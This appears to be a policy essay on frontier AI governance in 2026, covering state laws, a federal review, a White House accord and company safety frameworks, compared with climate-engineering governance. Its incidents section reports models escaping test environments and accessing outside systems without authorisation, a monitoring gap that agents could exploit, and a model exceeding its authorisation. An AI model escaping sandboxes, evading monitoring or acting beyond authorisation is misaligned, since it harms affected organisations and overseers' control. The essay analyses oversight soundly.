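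California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They can publish these disclosures on the day of release, which leaves others no time to object beforehand.

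California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to block 99.9% of dangerous requests than a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards.

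SB 53 regulates companies' internal use of their models more extensively than EU law does. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these risks, even if the public cannot use the models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with disclosure duties close to California's. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

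Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. These audits check whether companies do what they claim, but they may come months after a release, so they are more useful for correcting a company's practices than for stopping a particular model. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

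| Law | Main duties | Power over a release | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents | Fines, with no power to refuse a release | January 2026 |
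| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Fines, with no power to refuse a release | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of compliance | Audits check compliance and are not permits | Audits from 2028 |

Of these duties, the EU's requirement to reduce systemic risks is the closest to a safety standard, because it doesn't depend only on a company's own promises. The American laws mostly require developers to produce evidence, as Casper and colleagues recommended, and let them decide what to do about it.

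### The federal review

The US government has its own review of new models, which companies may decline to join. President Trump ordered it in June, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order printed in the Federal Register. The procedure has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
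2. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose partners who will receive the model early, so that they can use it to find and repair weaknesses in important systems.

The third step is a practical precaution because it gives defenders time before attackers have the same tool. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes how Anthropic had already tried this in April, when it gave its Mythos model to selected partners first.

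But the tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was not unusually good at breaking into computers would not qualify as a covered model. Even for hacking, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes a tension in policy, because the abilities that strengthen computer defences also help attackers.

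The administration finished the framework for this review by early August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked for the framework's release so that Congress and the public could oversee the review. There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the basic rules, such as who makes the decisions and what officials do if a model does badly.

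The review is voluntary, but the government can stop a model in less formal ways, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use them again against a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato objects that the government has published no threshold for doing this and that companies have no clear way to appeal.

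Cato is right about the lack of criteria but overstates the case in claiming that companies cannot go to court. A company can sue over an export order, though a judge will find the order hard to review if officials never have to explain it. The government can therefore stop some releases without the rules and review that governance before deployment requires.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should have:

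1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord reaches further than the EU Act in that it covers training. But it creates no legal duty, and it doesn't specify which findings should prevent a release. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it may later make sense to put the measures into law.

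The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish companies for deceiving the public, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. The FTC has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But to prove deception, the promise must be clear enough to show that the company broke it. That would be easy if a company promised an outside audit and never hired an auditor, but harder if it promised "robust" controls and had mediocre ones.

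Cato also likes that companies can choose their own auditors, who don't need a government license. This avoids the delays of a licensing system, but has the same weakness as the private inspections Ball prefers. Publishing the auditors' findings would help, because outsiders could then compare them with what later went wrong.

The companies agreed to their first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a board committee to meet by 31 January. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any agreed minimum standards to check against. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility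 Accord* (2026), a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due around the start of February.

### How a company's if-then commitment works

The companies themselves write the most specific rules about dangerous abilities. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a framework for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these frameworks use a version of the if-then commitment that Karnofsky recommends.

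For each danger, such as biological weapons, the company defines a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which it requires more safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold before those safeguards are ready, the company should stop training it or hold back its release.

Stelling and colleagues want both the warning sign and the matching safeguard to be measurable. Suppose the warning sign is that novices who use the model complete three times as many steps of a dangerous task as novices with a search engine. The safeguard might be a filter that blocks all but one in 1,000 harmful requests. To justify these numbers, a company must work out how a person might cause harm and how much risk would remain with the filter in place. It also needs to decide beforehand how much remaining risk it will accept, because otherwise it can call whatever its safeguards achieve acceptable.

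Thresholds need a safety margin too. Developers may test a model in March, improve how it uses tools in April, and find in May that it can do new things. A company that waits to act until a model has clearly crossed a threshold may find out only after customers have the model.

### Safeguards for dangers a developer could not rule out

Tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a company adds safeguards only after proof of a dangerous ability, it will release a model without them when test results are inconclusive. Adding safeguards unless tests rule the ability out covers these uncertain cases and places the burden of proof on the developer, at least for the decision about safeguards.

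Anthropic followed the second rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one Anthropic trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, while those who also used Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, although it did not conclude that the model had crossed it.

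Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 under its next level of protection, ASL-3. Separate programs monitored what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow range of material about such weapons. The company also made the model harder to steal. It called the measures precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove them if further study showed they were unnecessary.

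In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability, but it still treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations for biological threats and planned to act against accounts that misused the system.

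In both cases, the danger was plausible and had some experimental support, and the measure taken was much milder than a ban. The European Commission's guidelines on precaution would recommend much the same, including a review as the evidence improves. The safeguards' filters can block legitimate questions from biologists, but Anthropic and OpenAI could still sell their products. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would follow its framework if that meant giving up a release.

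### What do the frameworks promise?

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises decisions about them. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

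Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

The gap was largest for governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that combined the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. These failings are harder to excuse than weak methods for measuring danger, because a company can appoint a risk officer without any scientific advance.

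Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Readers of such a framework cannot predict what the company will do when a model fails a test.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that they checked whether commitments were present more than how good they were. Their benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment. Someone with a different view of risk management might weight the criteria differently.

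Anthropic's score is for a framework that the company has since replaced. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it now relies more on publishing safety goals and reports on the risks of its models.

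Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace and a company that had fallen behind would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models. This is a reasonable objection to a unilateral pause, and it is why the proposals to pace development depend on coordination. It is a weaker reason to drop a pause for a specific model that a company cannot make safe, because training or releasing that model adds danger whatever competitors do.

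If several companies adopt the same condition, each may wait for the others, and none may pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but the state doesn't have to agree with the justification.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

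In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet during an evaluation and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after the attack on Hugging Face in July and has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

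The first slowdown came in August, when OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, was much better at hacking than its predecessors and paused some internal work on it to add stricter safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's own framework. OpenAI acted before it had confirmed that Astra reached this level. The decision is a clearer example of precaution than the safeguards of 2025 because this time the company delayed its own work.

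In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it.

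The pause was useful because OpenAI learned something specific during it. But the evidence that training could safely resume came mainly from OpenAI. On 22 October, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

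OpenAI also chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month because of safety concerns, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The decision is better evidence than the cases of 2025 that a developer will sometimes put its own standard ahead of a product. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including the FTC's investigation and the damage that another break-in would do to its reputation.

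No statute specifically required OpenAI to pause or to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but SB 53 gave OpenAI's own framework some legal force. That framework requires safeguards for a model with Critical abilities even during development, so ignoring the evidence about Astra might have exposed OpenAI to a fine in California. But the state would have been enforcing a standard that OpenAI had chosen, and the fine would have been tiny compared with the company's revenue.

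It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-ins. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company during a hacking evaluation might or might not meet these definitions. Lawmakers who want such attacks reported should make unauthorised access to outside systems a reportable event, even if no one is hurt.

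OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by its own employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases. The company now regards training frontier models without live internet access as responsible, and it monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

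These reviews work like stage gates, and the one before internal use comes at a point where most laws require little. But the company controls the reviews. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

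## How far does the comparison between climate engineering and AI hold?

Nobody appears to have derived an AI proposal from the Oxford Principles. OpenAI's staged reviews resemble stage gates, and California's disclosure law resembles the third principle, but both could have come from elsewhere. Hatz (2025) writes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles draw on frameworks such as product safety law and responsible innovation. The University of Oxford describes the Oxford Principles themselves as the product of a decade of research on regulating new science, including work on public attitudes to genetically modified food, nanomaterials and human enhancement. The rules for climate engineering and AI probably look alike because both draw on older arguments about new technologies.

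A code can easily cite the work it draws on, and AGU's *Ethical Framework Principles for Climate Intervention Research* names the Oxford Principles among the work it builds on. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) has five guiding principles, as the Oxford Principles do, but a matching number is much weaker evidence of influence.

### Published comparisons

Most of the direct comparisons come from people who work on SRM. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) chose to study AI, gene editing and carbon removal for lessons that might apply to SRM. They expect AI to offer lessons about security and restraint, but they don't assume that a solution from one field will work in another.

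In June 2026 the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG) brought nearly twenty specialists in AI, climate intervention, public health and energy to Washington. *Readiness Is Not a Destination* (Peterson 2026) reports that they found similar problems in their fields, such as deciding under uncertainty and coordinating many separate institutions. They agreed that principles cannot govern research without institutions to apply them. One participant asked who benefits if governance stays weak. Another worry was preparing for the wrong danger, as households did when they bought duct tape and plastic sheeting after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is an organiser's account of a discussion, so it shows what specialists think the fields share but cannot establish whether they are right.

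Schwab's *Governing the Unprecedented* argues that a few actors could impose either SRM or AI on everyone, that the chance to govern such a technology shrinks once investors arrive, and that licensing AI before deployment is therefore overdue. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay as too reliant on a language model, so its argument has to be judged on its merits. The essay is right that governance gets harder once investors arrive, but a licence that suits SRM may not suit AI, because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, while spraying the stratosphere has one main purpose.

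*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) identifies a more basic difference. It treats the dilemma of early control as common to many technologies, but calls AI an extreme case because it "can misuse itself". Sulphate particles cannot work around a safeguard, but OpenAI's models did in 2026.

A comparison can be useful even where it fails. Critics often object that nuclear technology and AI are too different to compare. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, replies that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. Finding out why one of the Oxford Principles would fail for AI can be informative in the same way.

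| Oxford Principle | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI | Where the transfer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate as a public good | Laws that regulate private developers in the public interest | Companies own the models and sell access, so there is no presumption against exclusive private control |
| Public participation | Elected legislatures, and the Superintelligence Statement's demand for public support | Nearly everyone is affected, but in different ways and by many separate decisions |
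| Disclosure | Published safety frameworks and reports on new models | Some details would help attackers, and companies have trade secrets |
| Independent assessment | Outside evaluators and auditors | Evaluators depend on developers for access, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Governance before deployment | Proposed licences | AI is already in use, so the rule can apply only to new models or new uses |

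### How much should developers disclose?

Open publication is more dangerous for AI than for climate engineering. Once an AI company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. A reader would still need a fleet of specially modified aircraft to use Stardust's particle if Stardust published the formula.

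Rayner and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict publication. An AI developer could often meet that burden for the weights of a dangerous model, or for instructions that get past its filters. It would struggle to do so for test results, incident reports or the rule it uses to decide whether to release a model. For example, a developer can report that a filter failed in four of 300 attempts without revealing which four requests succeeded.

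Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy, because a rival that copies a training method may cost the company money without endangering anyone. *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* observes that Make Sunsets and Stardust are accountable first to investors or customers, and only then for transparency. AI companies have similar incentives. Casper and colleagues propose giving the authorities full records and the public redacted copies, which would protect legitimate secrets without letting a company alone decide what counts as one.

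Officials can also keep too much secret. McLaren (2023) warns in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering* that if governments treat SRM as a matter of national security, research may go on in secret with little public scrutiny. The classified American tests of AI hacking ability raise the same problem. Secrecy also may not last. Hatz cites a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even under wartime security.

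### Who should take part when everyone is affected?

A global SRM programme would affect everyone, but most decisions about AI affect fewer people. If a hospital wants to use a model for diagnosis, it can consult its patients and staff. But a model that could help someone start an epidemic endangers people who have never used AI. Nobody can collect informed consent from eight billion people, so the public has to take part in decisions about such dangers through representatives.

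DSG's *SRM Governance Horizons* lists what a society needs to govern SRM: access to information, authority to decide, representation, legitimacy, and the ability to slow or stop a harmful course. When OpenAI paused its training in September 2026, the company had the information and the ability to stop. The public had no authority over the decision to resume and no representation in it.

This problem is also unsolved in SRM governance. Jinnah and Dove find that scientists and others in the Global North have largely driven that governance. CSPO's *Engineering our Planet* (2026) describes one response, a residency programme that places fellows from the Global South in governance work. An AI treaty that began with the United States and China would start with a similar imbalance.

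Good consultation is also slow. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent several months studying gene splicing, and an AI company may replace its best model in that time. It makes more sense for the public to help set the rules, including how much risk is acceptable, and for reviewers to apply them to each model.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten actors could each start a project that would do more harm than good. They all want to do the right thing, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one proceeds. With fifty such actors, that chance rises to about 92%.

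A project that any one actor can start alone goes ahead on the judgement of whoever is most optimistic about it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with the related "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

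Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone. An Effective Altruism Forum entry edited by Schubert (2022) lists ways to follow it, including deciding as a group, discussing the decision first, or deferring to the others. If at least six of the ten actors had to approve the project, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall below one in 300,000.

The 40% figure assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together 5% of the time, and voting would not help. AI developers use similar methods and tests, so the curse may be milder for them, but voting would also help less. Developers are not purely altruistic, however. If commercial pressure raised each one's chance of wrongly going ahead to 15%, the chance that at least one did so would be about 80%.

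Conformity can also block good projects. If each of the ten had a veto and a 5% chance of misusing it, they would have a 40% chance of blocking a beneficial project. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to require group approval for every invention. Approval is easier to justify for acts that nobody can undo, such as introducing rabbits to Australia, an example from the forum entry.

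The curse therefore fits the release of model weights well, because one company's mistake is enough to release them and nobody can recall the copies. It fits a model on a company's own servers less well, since the company can withdraw it. SRM falls in between, because a country can stop spraying, but stopping suddenly after years of use would be dangerous.

### The free-driver problem

Countries could agree on all the facts about SRM and still want different amounts of cooling. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, puts the cost of SRM at around $8 billion a year, cheap enough for one determined country to pay for alone. If others cannot easily reverse the cooling, the country that wants the most cooling will set the level for everyone. Emissions cuts have the opposite problem, because each country hopes others will pay for them.

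Suppose five countries with equal populations want to cool the planet by 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C. Without any rules, the fifth country cools it by 1.5°C. Weitzman counts a degree too much cooling as three times as bad as a degree too little, so he would require three-quarters of the votes to increase the cooling and only a quarter to reduce it. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 0.2°C, but only three would vote to go on to 0.5°C, so the cooling stops at 0.2°C. In Weitzman's model, this is also the level with the smallest total loss across the five countries.

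The result assumes that all countries make the same trade-off between too much cooling and too little, which he admits is a very strong assumption. He also calls his proposal "almost surely" naive. He suggests weighting votes by population, so China and India, which have over a third of the world's people, could together block any increase or force a reduction. The United States, with about 4%, could do neither and seems unlikely to agree to this.

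One state might also deliberately warm the planet to cancel another's cooling. *Distributed governance of Solar Radiation Management geoengineering* (Lockley, 2019) mentions this danger, known as counter-geoengineering. The amount of cooling would then no longer depend only on the country that wanted the most.

The free-driver model fits AI only in part. A developer that releases a dangerous model does impose its choice on everyone. But training a frontier model is expensive, and developers do it because customers and investors pay. Weitzman's free driver also gets exactly what it wants, but perhaps nobody in an AI race does, as Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause suggests. If several companies would all prefer a slower race, they might easily agree on one, and the hard part would be checking that nobody cheated. Inspection therefore matters more for AI than the choice of voting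 rule.

### Where should the gate be?

Both fields have trouble separating research from deployment. In SRM, commitments can build up long before deployment. DSG's *From Taboo to Assumed* describes how modellers made carbon removal part of the pathways to 1.5°C before political bodies formally considered it. McLaren counts expanding SRM research and approving large experiments as decisions in their own right, since they could weaken efforts to cut emissions as much as deployment could. A summary of the fifth principle in *Early Geoengineering Governance* similarly calls for addressing the legal, social and ethical implications before a project starts, as well as before deployment.

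Others would mainly restrict deployment rather than research. In *Hazy Ideas*, Gilman proposes a moratorium on SRM deployment that permits open research, and McLaren and Corry (2025) think an agreement not to deploy might make responsible research possible. Separating research from deployment would be harder for AI, because successful research leaves a company with a finished product. A researcher who releases a kilogram of dust is still far from being able to cool the planet, but a company can offer a newly trained model to millions of people without building anything else.

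Requiring approval before training is the only way to prevent a dangerous model from existing and being stolen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch" that could halt development as well as deployment, but concedes that it may be hard to tell dangerous work from harmless work that uses the same infrastructure. Reviewers would also have to rely on forecasts of what a model will be able to do, so a strict review would stop many harmless models.

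Requiring approval before release lets reviewers test a finished model, but customers may already be waiting for it. A review at that stage would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

The main decision should probably come before internal use, when there is a model to test but few people depend on it. A law would have to define this point, perhaps as the moment when a model first gets access to the live internet, the company's own code, or tools that work outside a sealed test environment. An inspector should check that environment's security before training begins, which doesn't require forecasting the model's abilities. Release would still need a separate decision, and the strictest test should apply to downloadable weights. OpenAI's current reviews follow roughly this order, but no outside body can refuse permission.

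### Does AI's head start make precaution urgent or unworkable?

AI already earns large revenues, while no one yet depends on SRM. AI companies also release new models every few months, whereas Stardust wants its SRM system to be deployable by 2030 (Peterson and Nicholson, *SRM Governance Horizons*, 2025).

These differences can make precaution seem more urgent. Every month, more businesses depend on AI, and developers sign contracts for data centres that they will need revenue to pay for. Bremmer and Suleyman call AI "hyper-evolutionary", and a regulator that takes five years to set up will face models far more advanced than those it was designed for. McLaren adds that the internet greatly increases AI's potential for harm.

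Precaution can seem unworkable for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI improves rapidly, is easy to copy and spreads to small developers whom the state can hardly monitor. It considers a single regime for all uses of AI unlikely to be possible at present. Binding international law may take years or decades to build, according to DSG's *Governance and Policy Resources*. *Addressing Social Science Questions about Solar Radiation Modification*, from Resources, reports an argument that a moratorium on SRM would stifle research without constraining the countries most likely to deploy it. An American licensing requirement for AI could likewise delay careful companies while developers elsewhere carried on.

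Delay also does more harm when a technology is already useful. Suppose a new model would prevent 1,000 more deaths a month than the existing one. A three-month review would then lead to 3,000 additional deaths. To save more lives than that on average, the review would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by more than three in 100,000. Such a reduction is plausible for a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, but not for a routine update.

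Both sides can bias this calculation. McLaren objects to comparing well-governed SRM with badly managed emissions cuts, and the same objection applies to AI review. Someone who assumes a new model will be used well should not also assume the review will be incompetent, and advocates of review should not assume every reviewer will be competent.

AI models that run on a company's own servers are easier to withdraw than SRM. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* argues that stratospheric spraying would need near-perfect governance for decades, whereas if a company has to withdraw a model from its servers, most users can go back to the previous one. Regulators can therefore accept more uncertainty about these models than about SRM or downloadable weights.

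The objections about speed and spread are convincing against requiring a licence for all AI, but much less so against requiring one for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that governing frontier AI is achievable. But smaller developers will eventually be able to build models as capable as today's best, so licensing frontier models mainly gives people time to prepare. Its value depends on how they use that time, for instance whether they repair the software that such models could attack.
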